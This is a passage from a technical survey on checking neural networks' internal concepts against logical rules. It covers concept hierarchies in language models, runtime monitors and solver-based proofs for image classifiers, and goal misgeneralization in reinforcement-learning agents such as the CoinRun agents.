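This measure is very strict. The dog chain has five levels with five versions each, so a model must answer all 25 questions correctly to pass. If it were right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass only about 60% of such chains. It would also fail a chain if it wrongly answered that the scene contains a fruit, which has nothing to do with whether dogs are mammals. Qin and colleagues also report a *conditional accuracy*, which is the share of higher-level questions a model answers correctly when it has answered the original question correctly. This is closer to the consistency measure that researchers use for detectors. To isolate logical violations, an auditor would count the cases where a model answers that the scene contains a dog but also answers that it contains no mammal.

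The study compared seven language models with versions further trained on pictures and text together. All but one of the further-trained versions did better than the originals, even though the test contained no pictures. Qin and colleagues considered whether the extra training could have changed what the models knew about categories or helped them apply what they already knew.

The evidence favors the second. When the researchers asked directly, "Is it true that a cat is a feline?", most pairs of models did about equally well, and they did well overall. The similarities between concepts in the token vectors were also almost the same within each pair, with correlations of at least 0.95. (This comparison used the whitening method of Park and colleagues, but it measured whether two models agree, so it doesn't depend on what right angles mean.)

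The differences appeared when the models were given a question in context. In one pair of models, built on Qwen2.5 7B, Qin and colleagues compared the vector for "dog" in the description with the vector for "mammal" in the question. The more similar these were, relative to the wrong categories, the more likely the vision-language version was to answer correctly. The connection was generally weaker in the text-only version. Qin and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't show that the similarity causes the right answers.

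These models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, are far behind the best models of late 2026, as are those in the experiments on lattices and chaining. Current models very likely make fewer mistakes on these questions. The finding more likely to hold for newer models is that a model can have a fact about categories available but fail to use it in a particular task. An auditor should therefore test a rule both directly ("Is a cat an animal?") and in contexts where the answer depends on it.

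### When answers and activations disagree

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, compared what they could read from a model's activations with what controls its answers. They fitted a linear map from a specific concept's activations in an earlier layer to its parent's activations in a later one, then ran the map backward to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". They measured *accuracy* and *causality* on parts of the hierarchy they had not used for fitting. Accuracy is how often the best-matching direction belongs to the correct parent, and causality is how often swapping directions changes the answer. For example, they would subtract "part of France" from the activations for "Paris", add "part of Germany", and check whether the model then rated Germany as more probable than France.

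The results for organisms show how far apart the two can be.

| Model | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could read the correct parent category from the activations four times out of five, but changing the direction they read it from rarely changed the model's answer. The model may use other directions to produce its answers, or it may store the same information in several places, so editing one has little effect. An auditor could therefore find a perfectly consistent hierarchy in these directions that has almost no influence on the model's behavior.

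A model's activations can also appear inconsistent when its answers are correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the direction that best matched "dolphin" at one level was Cetacea, the order of whales and dolphins, but at the next level up it was Fish. The activations for Leping, a city in China, matched India at one level and then Eastern Asia, which does not include India. Sakata and colleagues had kept only relations that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so it had presumably classified dolphins as mammals when asked. However, a quarter of this model's readings for organisms were wrong, and the researchers fitted a separate map for each level without requiring the levels to agree. Probe error is therefore the most likely explanation for the dolphin result, and an auditor would need more evidence before attributing the inconsistency to the model.

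Interventions can supply some of that evidence. If editing a direction changes the model's answers, the direction carries information that affects them, so a broken rule among such directions deserves more attention than one among directions with no effect. Sakata and colleagues tested whether one edit has the consequences that logic requires. They changed only a place's country, then asked separately about its region and continent. After they changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also rated Northern Africa above Western Asia as its region, and Africa above Asia as its continent.

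These edits only partly worked. When the new country was on another continent, the edit changed the model's answer about the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. If these figures cover the same places, then in at least 33% of cases the model favored the new continent but still favored the old country. This could not happen if the model worked out the continent from the country. It apparently gets much of its answer about the continent directly from its activations for the place, so its answers can agree on ordinary inputs even if no step makes them agree.

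## Do broken rules reveal errors in vision networks?

An image network's mistakes are often easy to identify, such as a missing box around a pedestrian, so researchers can check whether they coincide with broken rules among the network's internal concepts. One early demonstration monitored person detectors for violations of a single rule. Another tried to prove that a classifier obeys certain rules everywhere within a region.

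### Limbs without a person

*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) tested the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. A detector breaks this rule when one of its hidden layers registers a head or limb but its final output contains no person. It may then have missed someone who is partly hidden.

The experiments used two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. EfficientDet D1 is about a third of the size of Mask R-CNN. Both detectors draw boxes around people but output nothing about body parts, so Schwalbe and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden layers to find eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, without changing the detectors. Each probe produces a *concept mask*, which scores every position in the picture between 0 and 1.

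They applied the rule to single pixels. A pixel that shows a body part should lie inside a box that the detector has drawn around a person. With pixels as the individuals, this is the subsumption

Eye ⊔ Arm ⊔ Wrist ⊔ Leg ⊔ Ankle ⊑ InPersonBox.

A violation then also shows where in the picture the rule fails, so a car could ignore an alarm far from its path.

Schwalbe and colleagues compared yes-or-no logic with fuzzy logic. In the product version of fuzzy logic, a pixel that scores a for body parts and b for "person" raises an alarm of strength a × (1 − b). An arm at 0.8 where "person" is at 0.1 gives an alarm of 0.72. The residuated implications described earlier did badly because tiny scores can produce large alarms. On a background pixel with a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the residuated product implication has degree 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so the alarm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The formula a × (1 − b) gives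 an alarm of about 0.02 for the same pixel.

To rate a whole picture, they averaged the pixel alarms over every 33-by-33-pixel square, about the height of a head, and took the highest average. They counted a picture as faulty if, judging by boxes people had drawn, the detector had missed at least half of the pixels in at least one such square.

### How many errors the rule caught

The fuzzy-logic results below use product logic. AUC is the probability that the monitor rates a random faulty picture above a random sound one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

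| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the rule, averaged over pixels | 0.992 | 0.982 |
| AUC, yes-or-no logic | 0.619 | 0.671 |
| AUC, fuzzy logic | 0.632 | 0.689 |
| AUC, fuzzy logic with calibrated probes | 0.632 | 0.696 |

The consistency scores are high because most pixels show background, where no body-part probe fires, so the rule holds automatically. The shortfall from 1 is more informative, and EfficientDet's is more than twice as large as Mask R-CNN's.

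Fuzzy logic helped only a little. EfficientDet's AUC rose from 0.671 to 0.696, and some of that gain came from calibrating the probes. The benefit was larger when the alarm threshold was left at its default of 0.5. EfficientDet's F1 then rose from 0.42 with yes-or-no logic to 0.50 with product logic and 0.56 with Łukasiewicz logic.

Schwalbe and colleagues report that 27.7% of the test pictures were faulty, and that the monitor could catch at least 98% of EfficientDet's faulty pictures with a precision of at least 60%. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because flagging every picture would have caught all of EfficientDet's faulty pictures with a precision of about 60%. The 27.7% fits only Mask R-CNN's scores, while EfficientDet's scores imply that about 60% of its pictures were faulty. When recall counts far more than precision, all six versions of the monitor have the same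 best score, which is the score a monitor would get by flagging every picture if 60% were faulty.

With a stricter threshold, the monitor could reach a precision of at least 95% while catching at least 10% of the faulty pictures. An alarm at that threshold therefore nearly always meant that EfficientDet had missed someone, although most faulty pictures did not trigger one.

EfficientDet's errors were easier to catch partly because they were more common, which raises any monitor's precision. But AUC, which doesn't depend on how common errors are, was also higher for EfficientDet. The rule can expose a missed person only if a probe still detects an eye or a limb, so EfficientDet probably missed many people whose body parts were represented in its hidden layers. In the pictures with the worst scores, Schwalbe and colleagues found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly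 hidden. Mask R-CNN tended to draw boxes that were too small around partly hidden people, and it seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets.

The concept masks were poor. Schwalbe and colleagues measured them with the overlap ratio from network dissection. The ratio ranged from 0.12 for wrists to 0.42 for eyes in Mask R-CNN, and from 0.06 for ankles to 0.30 for eyes in EfficientDet. If a mask and the true area are the same size, a ratio of 0.25 means that only 40% of each overlaps the other. The "true" areas were rough too, because the researchers drew them as circles and lines around joints that people had marked. Masks that spill over a person's edge cause false alarms along that edge, which is one reason for averaging over squares.

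They also tried the rule that a person should have a body part, which can expose boxes drawn where there is nobody. The AUC was at least 0.89, but the best F1 was only about 0.25. Boxes with nobody in them made up 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's detections and 0.03% of EfficientDet's. When errors are this rare, even a monitor that ranks them well raises mostly false alarms. The results were much better for larger boxes.

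### More wheels than ears

A monitor examines only the pictures it receives. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, wanted guarantees that extend to unseen pictures. They introduced Con_spec, a language for rules that relate a classifier's output to the relative strength of two concepts. A typical rule is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears,

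which requires the network to represent wheels more strongly than ears whenever it classifies a picture as a truck. Comparing two scores avoids the choice of a cut-off, but it assumes that both are on the same scale. The rule is also weaker than "trucks have wheels", because a faint score for wheels satisfies it if the score for ears is fainter still.

Mangal and colleagues tested ResNet18, a small standard image network, on RIVAL10, a collection of pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The network was 96.7% accurate. People had annotated the pictures with 18 attributes, such as "metallic" and "hairy", and the researchers treated an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had it. Trucks have 6 relevant attributes and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons of the form "relevant > irrelevant". The ten classes together gave 522 such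 comparisons.

ResNet18 has no text encoder, so they borrowed CLIP's. Let z be ResNet18's *embedding* of a picture, the 512 activations that feed into its final layer. They fitted an *affine map*, a matrix M and a constant vector d, so that

r(z) = Mz + d

comes as close as possible to CLIP's own vector for the same picture. The strength of "wheels" is then the cosine between r(z) and CLIP's vector for captions about wheels. On test pictures, the map explained 79% of the variance in CLIP's vectors (R² = 0.786). Most of the expected comparisons for trucks and cars usually held on these pictures, except those involving text.

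The map makes proofs possible because it turns each comparison into a linear condition. If u(wheels) and u(ears) are CLIP's vectors for the two concepts, scaled to length 1, then "wheels > ears" holds exactly when

(Mz + d) · (u(wheels) − u(ears)) > 0.

ResNet18's final layer is also linear, so "the network chooses truck" can be written as nine more linear conditions, one for each other class. A solver can search a region of embedding space for a point that the network classifies as a truck but fails the comparison. If no such point exists, the rule is proved for the whole region. Each search took at most a few seconds.

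### What the solver proved

Mangal and colleagues defined each region as a box, with a lowest and highest allowed value for each of the 512 activations. They tested only rules that held on more than 95% of the training pictures.

| Network | Boxes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP itself | within 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations of a class's average | a counterexample to every rule |
| ResNet18 | around all pictures it assigns to a class | the largest violations |
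| ResNet18 | around the correctly classified ones | smaller violations |
| ResNet18 | around groups with similar neuron activity (11 for trucks, 10 for cars) | the smallest violations, with different rules holding in different boxes |

For CLIP, they report results for 37 rules about trucks and 32 about cars, none of which could be proved even in the smallest boxes. For ResNet18, they conclude that rules hold only in small regions. In the larger truck boxes, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation, while "wheels > colored eyes" had a much larger one. Every rule held in three of the 21 small boxes, but each of those three contained a single point, so a proof there covers no more than a test on one picture.

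A counterexample need not correspond to any picture. Suppose two activations always rise together on real pictures, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest box around these points also contains (1, 0), a combination that no picture produces. With 512 activations, such combinations could fill most of a box. Mangal and colleagues often attributed violations to this kind of noise.

Monitoring finds violations on real pictures but can't rule out others. A proof rules out violations for every picture whose embedding falls inside the box, but a box small enough for the proof to succeed may cover few new pictures. Anyone relying on the proof would also have to check that each new embedding lies inside the box, because the solver doesn't analyze the layers that turn pixels into embeddings.

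Models that predict through explicit logical rules, as in the earlier example of black and white wings, allow proofs without any box. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) verified that one such model, trained on photographs of faces, never predicts wavy hair when it detects baldness, because every rule that could predict wavy hair requires "not bald". The proof covers all combinations of concepts, but it doesn't show that the "bald" detector recognizes bald people.

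### The proof is only as good as the map

In a proof about ResNet18, "wheels" means whatever the affine map sends toward CLIP's vector for wheels. If the map distorts what ResNet18 represents about wheels, then even with correct logic, the solver could prove a rule that the network's own representation breaks or reject one that the network obeys.

Mangal and colleagues give an example in which ResNet18 misclassifies a photograph of a ship as a frog. CLIP classifies the photograph correctly from the pixels, but when its classifier receives ResNet18's embedding through the map, it also chooses "frog". They take this as evidence that the two embedding spaces don't fully match.

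*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same group, treats the same pattern as evidence of an error in ResNet18's encoder, meaning all the layers before the last. But either the encoder or the map may have lost the information that the picture shows a ship. The map can't be ruled out, because it leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained.

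### Locating errors and catching them as they happen

Hu and colleagues used the map to work out which part of ResNet18 causes its mistakes. If CLIP's classifier gets the right answer from the mapped embedding, they attribute the mistake to the final layer, which they call the head. Otherwise, they attribute it to the encoder. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test pictures, and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of those 145 mistakes to the encoder and 84 to the head.

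To test the method, they damaged the network in known places. When they randomized two neurons in every convolutional layer of the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they randomized weights in the head, it attributed 4,571 errors to the head and 101 to the encoder. But when they damaged only one block of the encoder, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head, so the split between 61 and 84 is quite uncertain.

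For each picture, Hu and colleagues also recorded which of the 324 possible comparisons between two attributes held. Among misclassified trucks, the eight encoder errors broke many of the expected comparisons, especially those involving wheels or text. Some of these held 25 to 45 percentage points less often than on correctly classified trucks. The 14 head errors broke hardly any. This is partly by construction, since an error counts as a head error only if CLIP still recognizes the mapped embedding as a truck. Still, if the hidden layers represent a truck properly and the last layer then chooses the wrong class, a rule about hidden concepts can expose the mistake only if it also connects them to the output, as the rule about limbs and persons does.

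They then built a monitor that checks each new picture's pattern of comparisons against typical patterns for correct and incorrect classifications. They report a detection accuracy of about 80% for misclassifications, but in their totals the monitor flagged only 16.3% of misclassified pictures and passed 95.1% of correct ones. For single classes, the share of misclassified pictures it flagged ranged from 50% to 100%, so no average of these figures can be 16.3%. Each class figure is also based on about four misclassified pictures.

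If the totals are right, most of the monitor's alarms would be false. Out of 10,000 pictures, ResNet18 would misclassify about 326, and the monitor would flag 53 of them along with about 474 correctly classified ones. The monitor did better on *adversarial* pictures, which are altered slightly to fool the network. In four of five tests, it caught between 63% and 74% of these while passing 79% to 95% of unaltered pictures. In the fifth test it caught only 10%, but that attack rarely fooled ResNet18.

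### Which concepts does a prediction depend on?

As with language models, interventions can show which concepts a vision network's prediction depends on. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) map an embedding into CLIP's space, remove chosen concept directions, map the result back and check whether the prediction changes. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. The concept "harbor" alone was enough to preserve one correct classification of a ship.

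Many of these sets mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. One common set for pictures that CLIP correctly classified as ships combined boat, wreck and sea with sausage. Testing only "boat > ears" would have given no reason to suspect this. For networks other than CLIP, however, erasing a concept depends on mapping to CLIP and back. VGG19, an older image network, appeared to rely on irrelevant concepts most often, but Canizales and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the quality of its maps more than the network itself. The results also depend on the erasure method. For pictures of cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, one search found about 42 sufficient sets per picture with one method and none with another.

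### Searching for pictures that break a rule

One can also start from a real picture and look nearby for one that breaks a rule. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed this for rules such as

red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign.

Linear probes on hidden layers detect "red" and "octagonal", and fuzzy logic turns the rule into a formula with a degree of truth. Because the formula is differentiable almost everywhere, a program can calculate small pixel changes that lower that degree.

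An ordinary adversarial attack searches only for a changed output, so it would miss a violation of "not octagonal ⇒ not a stop sign" in which the network still recognizes the stop sign but the "octagonal" probe no longer fires. Dankworth and Schwalbe also prove that adding concepts to the condition can never enlarge the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. For example, an attack that breaks the first rule must remove the label "stop sign" while both probes keep firing, whereas an ordinary attack only has to remove the label.

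Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper with the same title, retrained networks on the inputs that such searches found. These networks resisted attacks about as well as networks retrained in the ordinary way and relied less on unwanted associations. The tests covered several image networks and a task processing computer code.

Small changes to the pixels can fool a probe as easily as they fool the network, so some of these inputs may show only that the "octagonal" probe is fragile. But retraining on the inputs reduced the unwanted associations, which probably would not have happened if this were true of all of them. Dankworth and colleagues prefer trained probes to CLIP for such checks because CLIP can fail to distinguish similar terms, such as "circle" and "octagon". They also point out that Mangal and colleagues read every concept from one layer, although simple shapes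 may be clearer in earlier layers.

The choice of test pictures can matter as much as the method. In *COCOLogic-V2*, Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify MS COCO photographs by ten rules, such as "a couch or chair, and no person". For each rule they collected *near-boundary* pictures, which fail it by a single condition, such as a chair with a person. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, had a balanced accuracy of 86.8% (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative pictures) but classified only 40.5% of near-boundary pictures correctly. The only system that clearly beat chance on these pictures was given the correct object labels, so it didn't have to recognize the objects.

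That benchmark tests whether networks learn the rules of a task, not whether their internal concepts obey an ontology, but an auditor could choose pictures in the same way. For the rule about limbs and persons, pictures of animals and puppets without people would be good candidates, because their limbs might trigger the body-part probes when the detector correctly reports no person.

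## What does a violation say about misgeneralization?

The rule about limbs and persons can expose a missed pedestrian, but that is a single error on one picture. Misgeneralization is a broader fault in which a model behaves as intended in training but applies an unintended rule to new inputs. A broken axiom could be an early sign of misgeneralization, but an axiom can fail for six reasons, and only the last one in this table is evidence about the model.

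| Source of the violation | How it could break Dog ⊑ Animal |
|---|---|
| Wrong name | The "animal" detector really responds to large animals outdoors |
| Weak probe | The "animal" probe misses some dogs because it had too few training examples |
| Badly set threshold | The "animal" score for a terrier falls just under the cut-off |
| Artefact of the extraction tool | An SAE's "dog" feature has absorbed its "animal" feature |
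| Faulty axiom | The auditor's "dog" class includes toy dogs, which aren't animals |
| The model's own representation | The network represents the terrier as a dog but not as an animal |

A mislabeled detector can be hard to distinguish from a fault in the model. If every extraction method yields an "animal" detector that responds only to large animals outdoors, the network probably has no general concept of an animal.

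### Separating the causes

Five tests, done in sequence, can narrow down the cause of a violation. Experiments support some of the steps, but nobody appears to have run all five on one set of axioms, so the case for the full sequence rests on argument.

The easiest test is to count violations at many thresholds, varying each detector's threshold separately. If the violations vanish at thresholds where both detectors still do well on labelled pictures, the choice of threshold caused them. It isn't enough for the violations to vanish at a very high "dog" threshold, because the detector hardly ever fires there.

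The auditor then swaps the extraction method, for example by replacing an SAE feature with a neuron or a text direction. A violation that appears with only one method probably comes from that method. If several methods show the same violation, it more likely comes from the network, but the methods may all have learned from the same biased pictures.

Next, the auditor should run a probe trained on the layer's raw activations. If the probe detects an animal in the pictures where the SAE feature did not fire, the layer contains the information and the SAE lost it, as happened with "short" and the letter S. If the probe also misses the animals, the auditor should compare the number of misses with the probe's known error rate.

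A successful probe may also have learned the concept by itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It compares the probes with a baseline to estimate how much of their accuracy comes from what the agent represents. An auditor could similarly train the same kind of probe on the pixels. If that probe does equally well, the activation probe's accuracy is weak evidence about what the network represents.

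Probes can misgeneralize too. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses training examples whose setting nearly determines their label, so a concept direction can score well in training by encoding only the setting. The paper then weakens, removes or reverses that link in the test data. An auditor who trained an "animal" probe on outdoor pictures could see it fail on indoor ones and wrongly blame the network. Before attributing violations on new data to the network, the auditor therefore has to measure the probe's accuracy on labelled examples of that data.

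People should then look at the remaining counterexamples. If they are toy dogs, which aren't animals, that suggests the axiom is faulty. If the "animal" detector misses only small dogs on sofas, the label "animal" is probably too broad for it. It helps to inspect a random sample as well as the worst cases, since the worst cases may all have one unusual cause.

In the last test, the auditor strengthens or removes the "animal" direction in the activations and watches the network's behavior. If the network mishandles the terriers that break the axiom, and strengthening "animal" corrects the error, the missing concept probably contributed to it. If the intervention changes nothing, the result is ambiguous, as it was for Qwen3 14B.

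Several causes can operate at once, so it makes sense to sort the violations by cause. Suppose 200 of 1,000 dog pictures break the axiom. A better cut-off removes 90 violations, a probe on the raw activations detects an animal in 70 more, and 12 of the remaining pictures show toys. If the probe misses 2% of dogs, it would miss about 20 of the 1,000 anyway, so the 28 violations left are very weak evidence against the network.

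### CoinRun: the wrong goal without a broken axiom

A violation that survives all five tests may still not involve misgeneralization, and a model can misgeneralize without violating any of the constraints. The best-known example of the latter involves CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin.

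Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Success rates can partly hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59% of levels.

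To put the case in description logic, let the individuals be the moments when an agent completes a training level. Let AtCoin contain the moments when the agent is at the coin, and AtEnd those when it is at the end of the level. The two classes have the same members, so AtCoin ⊑ AtEnd and AtEnd ⊑ AtCoin both hold. We therefore can't tell from these levels whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

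An ontology for the game might include the axioms that coins are objects and that no coin is a wall. An agent could represent coins and walls perfectly, satisfy both axioms and still run to the wrong place. The fault would be in which concept guides its actions, and these axioms don't cover that.

Moving the coin separates the two classes but breaks no sensible axiom. An auditor who mined rules from the training levels would have found that AtCoin ⊑ AtEnd held without exception, and that rule would now fail. But it would fail even with perfect detectors, because the coin has moved, so the violation would reveal a change in the game and nothing about the agent.

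A useful rule would have to connect the concepts to what the agent is trying to reach, for instance

Pursued ⊑ Coin,

where the individuals are things in the level and Pursued contains whatever the agent is heading for. On the training levels the rule would appear to hold. With the coin halfway along, it would fail if the agent headed for the end wall. The auditor would need a reliable detector for Pursued, which is much harder to build than one for coins.

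The agent's *critic*, which estimates future reward, is close to such a detector. A separate part, the *actor*, chooses moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An auditor could therefore have caught the fault by testing the rule "a high estimate means that a coin is near", but only with images of a level's end without a coin.

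That rule would still have described only part of the agent. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. The critic seemed to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An auditor who finds an unintended rule in one part of a system can't assume that it governs the rest.

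The probes for such an audit could easily go wrong in the same way as the agent. If the auditor trains a "coin" probe on levels where the coin is always beside the end wall, the probe may learn to detect the wall. It would then fire at the wall on the new levels, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent mistook walls for coins. Training the probe on levels with the coin in many places avoids this, and the game can supply the labels.

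### Finding inputs that separate two rules

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the kind of level that a check needs. In the paper's example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, which usually leads to the same behavior as the true goal. Roughly, a level is *distinguishing* if a mouse could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal.

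They prove that training can leave the proxy in place if distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training can end with any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can therefore end with this policy.

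The theorem shows only that this can happen. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the CoinRun result, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

An auditor who samples inputs from the training data faces the same scarcity. If 1% of the inputs are distinguishing, the auditor needs to sample 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. At 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995, and if there are none, sampling can't find any. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (2026) makes a similar point about violations of implications in natural data. The auditor usually has to construct distinguishing inputs or search for them.

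Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the search part of training. An adversary picks the levels with the greatest *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. If the mouse ignores the cheese, moving the cheese away from the corner increases regret. Agents trained with current versions of this method misgeneralized less often than those trained on random levels, though some still did. An auditor could adapt the idea by searching for inputs on which the intended rule and a suspected proxy give different results.

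In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using training data that fit two exactly known rules. A model could check whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or whether they are properly nested. Every training string passed both tests or neither. The string ")(" passes only the first test, because it has one parenthesis of each kind but they aren't properly nested.

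All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar kinds of strings. On strings where counting and checking nesting give different answers, one group of models counted and another checked nesting. A small third group judged these strings by their first symbol alone, although it did not do this on familiar strings.

The axiom Nested ⊑ EqualCount is true by definition, so it wouldn't distinguish these groups even on the new strings. The informative rule is Accepted ⊑ Nested, meaning the model accepts only nested strings. A model that counts brackets satisfies this rule almost perfectly on familiar strings but violates it on strings like ")(".

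Li and colleagues could still often predict, without using the new strings, which rule a model would apply to them. In some models, certain attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to draw on) tracked the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings.

Removing these heads showed that some of them suppressed the nesting rule that their presence predicted. The effect of removing a head on familiar strings was only weakly related to its effect on new ones, so an auditor who intervenes should do so on the new inputs as well. An internal pattern can be a useful warning sign even if an intervention shows that it doesn't cause the behavior.

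Orderly behavior on new inputs is no proof of the intended goal either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. They gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

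σ(s(A) − s(B)),

where σ is the sigmoid. This forces the predicted preferences to chain: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the rest.

The agents' preferences were coherent, although nothing in training had required this. The preferences depended more on shape than on color, and agents trained on one goal and then another kept some of their preference for features of the first. Such an agent could pass a test of whether its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C) while pursuing something its designers no longer wanted.

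### Context bias in agricultural classifiers

Image classifiers often misgeneralize by relying on the background. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, from November 2026, examined networks known to do this. An earlier study had given trained classifiers only a 20-by-20-pixel patch from each picture, usually containing little or none of the plant. On WeedCrop, a collection of crops and weeds, the networks were still right 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Uneven class sizes explained only part of such results.

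In the new study, the researchers examined what the hidden neurons respond to in these patches. They covered five datasets, four network designs, five patch positions and three depths. In each layer, they chose 50 neurons whose activations varied a lot and were related to the network's confidence. A program measured visual properties of each patch, such as edges and texture, and sorted each measurement into intervals. The researchers then used DL-Learner for concept induction, searching for class expressions built from these intervals.

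They tested the expressions on the held-out 30% of patches. An expression passed if patches that fit it activated the neuron significantly more than other patches did, with at least a medium effect. At that threshold, ignoring ties, a random fitting patch activates the neuron more than a random other patch about two times in three. Of 48,013 expressions tested, 13,164 (27%) passed.

The average pass rate fell with depth, from 40.2% in the middle layers to 26.9% in the next group and 12.0% in the deepest. Some of this fall comes from the choice of properties to test. The researchers asked a language model which to test at each depth, so they tested edges and one kind of texture measure, which had the highest pass rates, only in the middle layers. The pass rate for another texture measure, which they tested at all three depths, fell less steeply, from 55% to 47% and then 34%.

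Networks that relied more on context did not have more neurons with a confirmed description.

| Dataset | Accuracy on patches, in points above chance | Expressions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford-102 Flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.16, which means very little with five datasets. There is also no strong reason to expect a relationship, because the pass rate measures how well simple visual properties describe the neurons. A network could represent soil texture clearly without using it to identify a weed.

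The study shows that concept induction can describe neurons that respond to background patches. It did not test whether the concepts predict the classifiers' errors, and it left interventions on the concepts to future work, so it is still unknown whether those neurons cause mistakes when the background changes. It also did not check for broken axioms, since its ontology describes intervals of measurements and contains no rules about plants or backgrounds.

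### Do violations predict failure on new data?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether inconsistency among a network's internal concepts predicts its failure on data that differ systematically from the training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting generalization failures a significant challenge for current interpretability methods in general. The closest results either use logical rules for a different purpose or predict failure without them.

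In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) used broken rules to spot unfamiliar pictures. They trained three networks to identify the type, color and shape of German traffic signs, and wrote rules such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal". Each rule has a weight learned from ordinary pictures, and when the networks' answers break a rule, the picture's score usually rises by that weight. The score was higher for an unfamiliar picture than for an ordinary one 86% of the time.

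That figure fell to 54%, close to guessing, when the three classifiers shared all their layers except the last. With strict rules instead of weighted ones, it was 48%. Sharing layers makes the set-up much closer to an audit, where all the detectors take their input from the same network. Kirchheim and Ortmeier had expected shared layers to produce correlated errors. If the shared layers turn a photograph of a bedroom into activations typical of a stop sign, the classifiers may well label it a stop sign, red and octagonal, which violates no rule.

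The experiment also measured how well rule violations detect unfamiliar pictures, rather than how well they detect failures. The unfamiliar pictures included rooms, landscapes and random noise, for which no traffic sign is the right answer. A rule can also help with detection without being true. For a collection of celebrity faces, a program searched for rules that helped detect unfamiliar pictures, and one of the five it chose was that everyone wearing heavy makeup has gray hair.

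Class hierarchies have predicted how well models perform on shifted data, but using the models' outputs rather than their internal concepts. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) measured how far a model's mistakes on ImageNet are from the right answer in WordNet's hierarchy. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for a car. They reasoned that a model that recognizes ostriches by their long legs will confuse them with other birds, while one that relies on the grass in the background may confuse them with lions.

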